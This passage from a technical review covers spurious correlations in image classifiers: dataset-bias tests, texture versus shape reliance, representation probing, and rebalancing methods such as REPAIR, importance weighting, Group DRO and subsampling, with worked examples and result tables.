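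*How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) also gives an opposing theoretical result. It proved that making a model larger always helps the minority in a setting where the two groups follow different rules. In Waterbirds, by contrast, one rule based on the bird works for both groups.

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) confirmed the role of memorisation in linear classifiers like those Puli and colleagues analysed. They proved that with very large samples and a very weak penalty on large weights, removing each example's individual noise is enough to make the classifier use only the core feature, despite the spurious correlation.

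Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, found another effect of size, which depends on the amount of data. They studied regression tasks in which the spurious feature adds no information once the core feature is known. With more examples than inputs and no penalty on the weights, linear regression does not rely on the spurious feature on average. With a moderate penalty, it does. Ordinary tuning, which chooses the penalty with the lowest error on data like the training set, still leaves some reliance.

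They then proved that a very wide model with fixed random features behaves like linear regression with an added penalty of

c × (number of inputs) / (number of examples),

where c measures how nonlinear the activation function is. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, this penalty was about 0.05 for the tanh function, and the model relied on the spurious feature. With a more nearly linear function, it was about 0.005, and the reliance almost disappeared. According to the formula, ten times as many examples would reduce the penalty by the same factor.

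### Adding data at random or from the minority

These theories disagree about what happens when a developer collects more data in the same way. The compression theory predicts that the model will switch from the shortcut to the core feature, and later perhaps to features of the environment. Bombari and Mondelli's formula also predicts less reliance on the spurious feature. In Li's example, however, more data makes the learner more likely to choose the shortcut, because the core feature is less reliable than the shortcut.

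More randomly sampled data does not remove either of the skews that Nagarajan and colleagues describe. The statistical skew depends on the minority's share, which stays the same. The geometric skew depends on the ratio r, which also depends only on the minority's share if the necessary weights grow as a power of the number of examples. Counting memorised examples leads to a similar conclusion. With ten times the data, the core feature would still require memorising more examples (4,800) than the spurious one (3,000). The outcome would change only if the data outgrew the model's capacity to memorise.

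The theories mostly agree on the effect of adding minority data. In the compression example, 2,000 examples with a 5% minority favour the spurious model, and 1,000 more random examples would not change this. Adding 200 minority examples would shift the preference to the robust model, with a description length of 1,110 bits against about 1,360 for the spurious model. In the memorisation example, about 210 additional minority examples would shift the preference to the core feature.

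New minority examples are more useful than copies, which reduce the statistical skew but leave the geometric skew unchanged. New examples also rule out chance correlations, as *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) shows for a rare class. A random yes-or-no feature has the same value in all n examples of that class with probability 2^(1−n). Among 10,000 such features, about 20 would have the same value in all of 10 examples by chance, but probably none would if there were 20 examples.

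More minority data does not always help. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that the amount of data from a subgroup is crucial to the model's accuracy on that subgroup in some cases and makes no difference in others. The paper relates this difference to how separable the subgroups are in the model's representation.

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a task in which balanced data hurt some models. Small transformers were trained to classify the sum of five whole numbers as odd or even, and the shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. When the shortcut was right for half of the 16,384 training examples, none of 30 two-layer networks with two attention heads classified every test example correctly. When it was right for 90% of the examples, 77% of the networks did. Among one-layer networks with a single head, the share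 fell from 33% to zero.

Chou and Hoang propose that the minority's errors come to dominate the gradient, as in the explanation for large learning rates. In the 90% condition, the minority's gradient was about 9 to 17 times as large as the majority's. The two-layer networks may have had enough capacity to use this signal to learn the real rule, but the researchers have not tested this explanation by intervening on the gradients. The shortcut carried no information about the label in the balanced data, so networks trained on that data failed more because the sum rule was hard to learn than because they relied on the shortcut.

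## Measuring bias in datasets and networks

The spurious feature in Waterbirds was chosen deliberately, so researchers know what to test for. With photographs collected from the web, they rarely know in advance which features were distorted by sample selection or which ones a network uses. To find out, they train classifiers to tell datasets apart, alter the cues in test images, or analyse the network's representation, though all of these methods can give misleading results.

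### Guessing where an image came from

If two datasets were fair samples of the same population, no classifier could tell which one a new image came from. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, used this idea in a test called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 images from each of 12 collections and trained linear classifiers on simple descriptions of them, such as small thumbnails. The best one identified the right collection for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing.

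Some of this accuracy reflects the collections' different purposes, since some were made for street scenes and others for single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test with cropped pictures of cars from five collections. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection mostly showed cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

They also measured the harm by training a car classifier on each of six collections and scoring it by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with cars above images without them. The average score was 53.4 out of 100 on new images from the same collection and 27.5 on the other collections. The size of the drop also depends on how hard the other test images are. A person classifier trained on the PASCAL collection scored higher on the other collections (27.1 on average) than on PASCAL (20.7), because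 two of the others were much easier.

Torralba and Efros suggest several causes of dataset bias besides selection. Photographers tend to frame an object in similar ways, annotators give the same thing different names, and the images labelled "not a car" cover only a small part of everything that is not a car.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming test with three much larger collections. YFCC contains 100 million photographs from Flickr, CC contains 12 million captioned web images, and DataComp contains a billion. After training on a million images from each collection, a convolutional network correctly named the source of 84.7% of new images, where guessing would get 33.3%. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

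Liu and He argued that the network had learned patterns in the content of the images. Its accuracy stayed between 75% and 81% when they changed the colours, added noise or blurred the images. They also tested its representation with a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained on a frozen representation to find out what information it contains. The probe classified ImageNet images into 1,000 classes with up to 34.8% accuracy, compared with 6.7% for a probe on a network with random weights. A probe on a network pretrained to fill in missing parts of images reached 68.0%.

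As a control, they drew three random samples from YFCC and trained a network to tell them apart. It could memorise the training images, but its accuracy on new ones was about 33%. The test cannot detect bias that the datasets share. The three samples were indistinguishable, yet each contained whatever bias YFCC has. Likewise, two photographers who both look for ducks at lakes could produce collections that no classifier can separate. Torralba and Efros had noted that measuring bias properly would require comparing a dataset with the whole visual world, which would itself have to be represented by a dataset.

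High accuracy is hard to interpret for a different reason. For two datasets of equal size with image distributions P and Q, the best possible accuracy is

½ + ¼ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible images x. It includes every kind of difference, however trivial. Suppose two collections show exactly the same subjects, but 90% of the images in one are large and 90% in the other are small. A classifier that looks only at size will be right 90% of the time.

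### Image size as a shortcut

In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) found that a difference of this kind explains much of the result. Images in YFCC, CC and DataComp tend to have different sizes. Researchers resize them to 224 by 224 pixels before training, but shrinking a large image and enlarging a small one leave different traces.

Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three types of network on the same dataset-naming task and got accuracies of 84% to 87%. They then gave the networks artificial textures that contained no objects. At 100 by 100 pixels, a size at which DataComp images are the most common, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to DataComp. At 640 by 640, where CC images are the most common, they assigned 49% to 57% to CC.

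In two further controls, the researchers altered real images. In the first, they shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 by 224, and accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%. In the second, they shrank each image to 224 by 224, enlarged it back to its original size and subtracted the original. Networks trained only on these differences reached 88% to 89% accuracy, slightly higher than networks trained on the images themselves.

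The artificial textures are the clearest evidence that the networks use resolution. The other two controls are harder to interpret. Accuracy after the extra resizing was still about twice that of guessing, and the resizing removes real detail as well as traces of size. Subtracting a resized image from the original leaves edges and small print, which could help a network recognise a product advertisement. Liu and He had also shrunk all the images to 64 by 64 pixels, which discards most fine detail, and still obtained 78.4%, so resolution is unlikely to explain the whole result.

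To measure differences in content, Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels to give similar representations to different crops and colourings of the same image. They compressed its features to 20 dimensions, grouped the images into three clusters without using the dataset names, and matched clusters to datasets in the way that gave the highest accuracy. Only 46.95% of the images were in the cluster matched to their own dataset, compared with 33.33% by chance. Without compression, the figure was 40.02%. The same method recovered the ten object classes of another dataset with 81.8% accuracy, so it can find large differences in content. Larger versions of DINOv2 did no better on the three web datasets.

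Some differences in content remained. Among the correctly clustered images, those from CC mostly showed people, clothes and interiors, those from DataComp showed products, logos and text, and those from YFCC showed outdoor scenes. When the researchers used CLIP to sort these images by theme, 84% to 86% of those from each dataset matched the theme expected for that dataset. But they had chosen the themes after looking at samples of the same images, so this was not an independent test.

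The conclusion depends on how well DINOv2 separates content from resolution. To check this, Saleknia and Sabokrou enlarged DataComp images with a network that sharpens detail but leaves the subject unchanged. They then tried to tell the enlarged images from the originals:

| Method using DINOv2 | Naming the three datasets | Telling originals from enlarged copies |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 50.0% |
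| Clustering | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| Linear probe | 66.9% | 76.6% |
| Fine-tuning the last part of the network | 85.7% | 95.4% |

The probe did better than guessing on the enlarged copies, so DINOv2's features contain some traces of resolution, although these are too weak to affect the clusters. The probe's 66.9% on the three datasets could therefore come from content, resolution or both.

Clustering can understate differences in content, which dataset classification tends to overstate. It groups images by their largest differences, such as whether they show a person or a landscape, and can miss a smaller difference in content that separates the datasets. Saleknia and Sabokrou also acknowledge that DINOv2 may miss specialised content that was rare in its training data, and that fields such as medical imaging may have no equally good model for assessing datasets.

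Differences in resolution can still introduce a spurious feature. If a developer merges two datasets and most of the waterbirds come from the one with larger images, a network can use traces of resizing to identify waterbirds. Training a classifier to name each image's source dataset cannot reveal this correlation, because that test doesn't use the task labels. The bias score in Li and Vasconcelos's REPAIR method does use the task labels, since it measures how well a chosen representation predicts them.

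### Preferring a cue and needing it

Knowing which features predict the labels in a dataset does not show which ones a trained network uses. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) tested whether networks rely on texture or shape, using photographs altered to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified a cat with the skin of an elephant as "Indian elephant" with 63.9% probability, whereas people mostly classified the images by shape. The same architecture learned to use shape when it was trained on images altered in this way, so the bias towards texture did not come from the architecture alone.

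Researchers usually summarise this *cue-conflict test* with one number, the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. A network that gives 10 shape answers and 40 texture answers on 100 images scores 20%. If a change in training reduces the texture answers to 10 and leaves the shape answers at 10, the score rises to 50%, although the network is no better at recognising shapes.

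*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out further problems with the test. The repainted images carried over colours and small contours along with the texture. The texture also covered the background, which made it more available than the shape. Human participants answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

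Their main objection is that a conflict measures preference, which can differ from reliance. Suppose a network decides between "cat" and "elephant" by the sign of

score = 3 × texture + 2 × shape,

where each cue is +1 for a cat, −1 for an elephant and 0 if it is missing. A cat with elephant skin scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the network answers "elephant", and it would side with the texture in every such conflict. But a cat without any texture scores 2, and the network still gets it right. It always prefers texture and never needs it. Burgert and colleagues note that the reverse is also possible, since a network may depend heavily on a cue that does not win in conflicts.

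To measure how much networks rely on each cue, Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and recorded how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They used 50 images from each of 16 categories. They cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the object's overall shape. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. Twenty people took the same test and saw each image for a fifth of a second.

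| Accuracy kept without | Overall shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| Vision transformer trained as part of CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

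Shuffling small pieces leaves the texture and colour inside each piece intact. A network that identified objects mainly by texture should therefore have performed well on the 6-by-6 grid, but the ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three quarters of its accuracy. With modern training, the same architecture kept more than twice as much accuracy, so this weakness also depends on more than the architecture.

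The gap between 80% and 28% exaggerates the difference between the cues, because the transformations were not equally thorough. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also adds straight edges between the pieces, which could themselves confuse a network. Modern training often includes images with missing or pasted rectangles, so networks trained this way may be more used to such edges. Most of the test images were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and results on harder images could differ.

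The two experiments agree more than the papers' titles suggest. The "texture" in the cue-conflict images included small contours, which Burgert and colleagues count as local shape. Both results are consistent with a network that recognises objects mostly from small details and makes limited use of how those details are arranged overall.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, directly tested whether networks use the arrangement of an image's parts. They generated sets of 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. Both pictures contain the same local details, and a network is correct only if it recognises both objects. With nine categories, guessing succeeds about 1% of the time. A ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Of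 two vision transformers with the same size and similar ImageNet accuracy, the one trained on labels scored 23.6% and the one trained to match images with text scored 77.8%.

The cue-conflict score measures whether a network chooses shape or texture, while the anagram score directly tests how well it can use shape. Training on repainted images raised the cue-conflict score substantially but had little effect on the anagram score. Across 86 models, the anagram score also correlated more strongly with whether a network relied on the object or the background (0.76, compared with 0.32 for the cue-conflict score).

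The features a network depends on also vary with its task. The ResNet-50s that Burgert and colleagues trained on medical images generally depended more on colour than networks for everyday photographs did. Networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, which is a sensible way to recognise fields or housing.

### Encoded, used and dominant features

Altering images shows which cues affect a network's output, but not what information about those cues its representation contains. A linear probe can show that a feature is *encoded*, meaning that a linear classifier can read it from the representation. It does not show that the network *uses* the feature, or that the feature *dominates* the representation by accounting for most of its variation.

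A simple example illustrates the difference. Let e, h and b be independent features that each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the representation be (3e, h, 10b). The last layer outputs e and h and gives the third number a weight of zero. A probe can recover all three features perfectly. The three numbers have variances of 9, 1 and 100, so b accounts for 91% of the total variance, although changing it has no effect on the output. The network needs h for half of its task, but h accounts for less than 1% of the variance.

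Lampinen and colleagues created a similar gap between e and h in trained networks. In their main experiment, a small fully connected network received 32 bits and had two separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was the parity of four others. They trained the network until it computed both correctly on new inputs, so the two features were equally important to its task.

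To measure dominance, they predicted the representation from each feature, which is the reverse of what a probe does. If φ(x) is the representation of input x with the average subtracted, f(x) is the value of the feature and W holds the best-fitting weights, the share of variance the feature explains is

R² = 1 − E‖φ(x) − W f(x)‖² / E‖φ(x)‖².

This gave the figures mentioned earlier, over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard one.

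Part of the gap came from the order of learning, since it narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a parity in many ways, using various intermediate results that spread the relevant activity over many directions. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also counted all the variance explained by the 16 possible patterns of the four bits. With this measure, and with the hard feature trained first, the gap disappeared.

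Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. This is partly because a yes-or-no feature present 10% of the time has a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for one present half the time.

Easy features did not always dominate. Some ResNets trained to identify the colour, texture and shape of a single object represented shape most strongly, even though they learned colour first. But in images with three objects, colour and texture explained more variance than shape. Fully connected networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, ended up slightly biased toward the hard feature.

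Analyses that focus on the directions with the most variance can miss a feature the network needs. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two such directions in a network's representations, the network still output the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one was no better than chance until they kept at least four. Sorting these representations into two clusters would probably recover the easy feature and miss the hard one. Clustering DINOv2 features could fail in the same way, so the low clustering accuracy on web datasets is weak evidence that the datasets barely differ in content.

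Dominance also affects what later classifiers learn. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished representations, with labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on the two features about equally when both were weak predictors, but favoured the easy one when both were strong. The easy feature's extra variance probably made it more available to the classifiers, as the larger scale did for the spurious feature in the earlier linear example.

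Probes can detect features that a network did not learn through training. In the same experiments, a probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Probe results therefore need to be compared with results from a network with random weights.

A probe can also rely on a shortcut. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes probes trained to tell whether a small patch of a photograph belongs to the main object or the background. A rule based only on position does fairly well, because photographers tend to put the object near the centre. The researchers therefore tested the probes on images with the textures replaced, and on artificial shapes that could not be identified from their position.

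Probes on the early layers did better than chance on ordinary photographs but only around chance on the altered images. For many of the 25 transformers, probes on the best layer, often near the middle of the network, stayed accurate with the new textures. These layers therefore encode a distinction between object and background that does not depend on texture. The method cannot show whether the networks use this distinction to recognise objects.

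Researchers can test whether a network uses a feature by changing the representation and observing the output. Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference between representations with and without a feature, then added it to or subtracted it from the representation of each test example. This reversed the network's answer about that feature every time and left its other answer unchanged, unless the change was extremely large. The method worked for both features, and the hard feature needed a smaller change because it accounted for less of the variance.

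This test covers only the features that researchers think to test. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues warn that researchers often choose these features with methods that favour high variance, so a successful intervention can confirm one feature's role while others go unnoticed. A strong intervention can also overwhelm the other features that contribute to an answer, making one cause look like the only one.

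## Rebalancing the training sample

A developer who knows which feature predicts the label too well in a dataset can rebalance the training examples to weaken that correlation. Some methods weight examples differently, some sample certain examples more often, and others discard part of the majority group.

### Reducing the weight of easy examples

RESOUND, a 2018 method by Yingwei Li, Yi Li and Nuno Vasconcelos, measured how strongly video datasets were biased toward objects, scenes and people. In REPAIR, Li and Vasconcelos replaced its score with one that always lies between 0 and 1 and that gradient descent can reduce. For a dataset D and a representation φ, the score is

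B(D, φ) = 1 − R*/H(Y).

H(Y) is the entropy of the labels, which is the average loss in bits of a classifier that uses only the class frequencies. R* is the lowest average loss that a linear classifier can reach using φ. The score is 0 if φ doesn't help predict the labels and 1 if φ determines them completely.

Suppose φ records only the background in the Waterbirds dataset. Waterbirds make up 23.2% of the training images, so H(Y) is 0.782 bits. The best classifier based on φ gives "waterbird" a probability of 1.6% on land and 85.2% on water, and its average loss is 0.243 bits. The bias is therefore 1 − 0.243/0.782 = 0.69. If all four groups were the same size, the bias would be 0.

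REPAIR gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and computes the score from weighted averages. It then alternates between two steps, while φ stays fixed. One step trains the linear classifier to reduce its weighted loss, which updates the estimate of the bias. The other changes the weights to reduce that estimate. Differentiating the score shows that an example's weight rises if its loss is more than 1 − B times the loss from class frequencies alone. With equal starting weights, the Waterbirds groups compare as follows:

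| Group | Loss using background (bits) | Threshold (bits) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.02 | 0.12 | Falls |
| Waterbird on water | 0.23 | 0.66 | Falls |
| Landbird on water | 2.75 | 0.12 | Rises |
| Waterbird on land | 5.99 | 0.66 | Rises |

Li and Vasconcelos tested REPAIR on their coloured digits. They used the final weights to select examples in four ways, such as keeping the half with the largest weights or keeping each example with a probability equal to its weight. All four reduced the bias toward colour, while discarding half the images at random did not. Networks trained on the selected images were also better at recognising grey digits.

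For videos of human actions, the researchers computed φ with a ResNet-50 applied to single frames. Videos of billiards, with their conspicuous pool tables, received low weights, and videos of people pushing each other received high ones. The researchers then compared three video models on datasets reduced by REPAIR and on random subsets of the same size. A model that classifies each frame separately lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on average, and two models that use motion lost 14 and 12. On one dataset, the single-frame model was more accurate than one of the motion models on the full data but less accurate after REPAIR had removed half the videos.

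These drops may overstate the models' reliance on single frames, because REPAIR also selected the test videos, and videos that are mislabelled or hard to recognise also get high weights. A test on a separate dataset avoids this problem. Li and Vasconcelos trained a motion model on 12 actions from Kinetics, a large collection of online videos, and tested it on HMDB51, which draws on films and other sources. Mean average precision rose slightly, from 61.5% with all the training videos to between 63.1% and 63.5% when REPAIR kept only 75%, 50% or 25% of them.

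REPAIR needs no labels for the spurious feature, but a developer must choose the representation φ. A representation of colour is a safe choice for digits because colour is irrelevant to the task. If φ also captured the bird when REPAIR was applied to Waterbirds, the method would reduce the weight of images in which the bird was easy to recognise and give relatively more weight to images with blurred birds or wrong labels.

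### Why weights lose their effect

Developers often weight the training loss directly instead of using weights to select examples. The weights determine which errors a small model makes, but they may not have this effect on a deep network that fits every training example.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each. They varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relationship. Each of 17 differently weighted models was a majority vote of nine networks, and on average 82% of these models agreed on a test image's label. Among networks that differed only in their random starting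 weights, 78% agreed.

The effect also faded when the researchers mislabelled 5% of the training images, and when they trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases. With extreme weights, BERT's predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle. Developers usually fine-tune it for three or four passes, so the weights can still matter in practice.

The earlier example of a geometric skew helps explain this. In that example, the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies a new minority bird with a core strength of 0.2. Suppose every majority bird also has a core strength of 0.2, and every minority bird in the training set has a strength of 1. If the majority makes up 95% of the data, a linear classifier trained with ERM gets the new bird wrong from the first step. If the loss gives both groups the same total weight, a classifier with a learning rate of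 1 gets it right for six steps and wrong from the seventh onward.

At large margins, an example's pull on the classifier is roughly e^(−margin). Multiplying this by a weight v gives

v e^(−margin) = e^(−(margin − ln v)),

so the weight has the same effect as reducing the example's margin by ln v. For a weight of 10, this is 2.3. The classifier gets the new bird right only if the minority's margin is more than twice the majority's. An advantage of 2.3 can be enough when both margins are small, but not when they have grown to 100.

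Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that a linear classifier approaches the maximum-margin solution under any fixed positive weights if it can separate the training classes perfectly. The weights then affect only how fast it converges, and larger weights on the examples nearest the boundary can speed this up. If the classifier cannot separate the classes, the weights change the final solution.

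In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extended this to weights that change during training. With squared error, each training step adds some combination of the training inputs to a linear model's parameters. If none of the inputs is a combination of the others, such steps can reach only one set of parameters that fits all the labels. Any weighting that reduces the training error to zero must therefore end at the same solution as ERM. Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide networks trained with squared error. For the logistic loss without a penalty, their proof covers only linear models.

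### How to make weights matter

Early stopping preserves the effect of the weights by ending training while the margins are still small. Penalising large parameters also limits the margins, and in Byrd and Lipton's experiments this restored part of the effect, while dropout, which does not limit parameter size, did not. The weights also kept some effect in a ResNet with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, but Byrd and Lipton could not explain why.

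The penalty has to be strong enough to stop the network from fitting the training data closely. For wide networks trained with squared error, Zhai and colleagues proved that if the training loss falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of ordinary ERM by at most an amount proportional to √ε. In their example with a linear model and six images of digits, ERM, fixed weights and changing weights all led to the same parameters under a weak penalty, but to different parameters under a penalty 100 times as strong.

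Byrd and Lipton object that the effect of the weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, which has no obvious connection to the imbalance the weights should correct. A developer who has calculated the right importance weights still doesn't know which penalty or stopping time will produce the intended effect.

Another option is to change the loss so that smaller groups need larger margins. If the minority's margin in the bird example must be at least 5 instead of 1, the conditions become

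0.2w_c + w_s ≥ 1 and w_c − w_s ≥ 5.

The smallest solution has a core weight of 5 and a spurious weight of 0, so it classifies the new bird correctly. A developer can get this effect by dividing the minority's scores by 5 inside the loss. Adding a constant to the scores would change the course of training but not the final classifier, for the same reason that a fixed weight does not change it.

Zhai and colleagues also describe a loss that falls as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. Under this loss, a larger weight changes the ratio between the groups' margins, so its effect can last as the margins grow.

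### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) changes the weights during training to focus on the groups with the highest loss. If L_g(θ) is the average training loss on group g for a network with parameters θ, Sagawa and colleagues look for the parameters that achieve

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).

Under ERM, a slightly lower loss on thousands of landbirds can outweigh a high loss on 56 waterbirds. Group DRO prevents this because its objective depends only on the group with the highest loss.

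Switching abruptly to whichever group has the highest loss could make training unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group. At every step, it multiplies each weight by e^(νL_g), where L_g is the group's loss and ν sets the speed of adjustment, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the network using the weighted sum of the group losses. Suppose four groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 1 and 2. If ν is 0.1 and the losses stay the same, the weights after ten steps are 9%, 10%, 22% and 59%. In practice, the loss on the worst group falls as the network learns, and the weight can move to another group.

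This method still fails if the network fits every training example, because all the group losses are then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with early stopping or with a penalty on large parameters up to 10,000 times the usual strength. Their ResNet-50s had these worst-group accuracies on new images:

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
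|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty, trained to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy, because when a network cannot fit every example, minimising the average loss favours the majority over the minority. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was only 35.7% even on the training images, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. With early stopping, Group DRO's average accuracy was slightly lower than ERM's, at 93.2% compared with 93.8% on Waterbirds and 91.8% compared with 94.6% on CelebA.

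Even under the strong penalty, Group DRO's accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 percentage points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues proposed adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant chosen by the developer. The added term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land, which pushes training toward a lower loss on the smaller group.

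More recent results on medical data are mixed. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong et al., 2026) reports that on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 41.7% to 74.5% but lowered average accuracy from 88.6% to 78.9%. On intensive-care records, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy only from 72.1% to 76.2%, and fixed group weights did equally well at 76.4%.

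On a registry of heart patients, Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 90.8%, compared with 93.3% for ERM. But accuracy is a poor measure on that dataset because one label is much more common than the other. In a related test, ERM detected only 2.3% of the positive cases and still had a worst-group accuracy of over 92%.

### Why discarding data can help

A simpler remedy is to discard examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest, so that the spurious feature carries no information about the label. This leaves 224 of 4,795 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 in CelebA.

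Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared this with balanced sampling, which keeps all the data but draws examples from small groups more often. They also tried both methods on classes instead of groups. They tested two image datasets and two text datasets: MultiNLI, where negation words are the spurious feature, and CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group. Worst-group accuracies were as follows:

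| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Class-balanced sampling | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Discarding to balance classes | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group-balanced sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Discarding to balance groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
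| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Discarding data to balance the groups did about as well as Group DRO except on MultiNLI, and each pass through the data took 5 minutes instead of 39. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that MultiNLI differs because its spurious feature, the presence of negation words, helps with only a small part of the data. These words appear in about 7% of the training examples.

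Balancing classes was less effective. In Waterbirds, it makes landbirds and waterbirds equally common, but 95% of each still appear on their usual background.

ERM's 85.5% on Waterbirds is much higher than its score in the experiments described earlier. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose the settings and stopping time with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Much of a specialised method's apparent advantage can therefore disappear when researchers tune ERM just as carefully.

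Balanced sampling and discarding both remove the correlation, but their effects differ in long training runs. Sampling an example more often has the same average effect as giving it a larger weight, and this effect fades once the network fits the data. Discarding examples changes which data the network has to fit. In an artificial task with 1,200 noise features, Idrissi and colleagues found that group-balanced sampling worked only with careful early stopping, while a classifier trained on the reduced data relied on the core feature even without it.

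*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) analyses this difference for maximum-margin classifiers, which depend on the most extreme examples in each group. Suppose the core feature is normally distributed within each group. Among 3,498 examples, the one furthest toward the wrong class is typically about 3.6 standard deviations from the group's average, but among 56 examples it is only about 2.3. This can produce a geometric skew even though both groups come from the same distribution.

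The classifier can use the spurious feature to move the majority away from the boundary and the minority toward it by the same amount. Ignoring small corrections, the hardest examples in the two groups are equally far from the boundary when the shift is (3.6 − 2.3)/2 = 0.65 standard deviations, and a larger shift would reduce the smallest margin. If the majority also has 56 examples, both extremes are about 2.3, and using the spurious feature no longer increases the smallest margin. Discarding data would not help in this way if the minority already contained examples as extreme as those in the majority.

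Training on fewer examples still gives the network less information about the core feature. The ResNet-50s in these experiments were pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helps explain why 224 images were enough. In Sagawa and colleagues' work on model size, a large network trained on the reduced CelebA data had a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 74.4% for the small network that did best with group weights.

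### Datasets with many groups

Waterbirds and CelebA have only four groups each, so *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) introduced image datasets with up to 144. The researchers rendered photographs in different styles, such as clouds or Chinese painting. They then made each of K classes appear mostly in its own style by reducing every other combination of class and style to a small fraction μ of its original size.

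Discarding data to balance the groups again matched Group DRO and sometimes beat every other method by a wide margin when μ was small. Mussard and colleagues suggest that Group DRO can give too much weight to small groups with noisy data. With 12 classes and 12 styles, no method that trained without group labels was significantly better than ERM on any of the eight datasets.

They attribute ERM's improvement to the greater variety of examples. But their design also made the shortcut less predictive as the number of classes grew. If all classes start at the same size, style alone predicts the class correctly with probability 1/(1 + (K − 1)μ). When μ is 10%, this probability falls from 91% for two classes to 48% for twelve. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of a weaker correlation.

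### Labels and overlap

These methods differ in what they need to know about the training data, but all of them need examples that break the spurious correlation:

| Method | Information needed for training | Examples needed |
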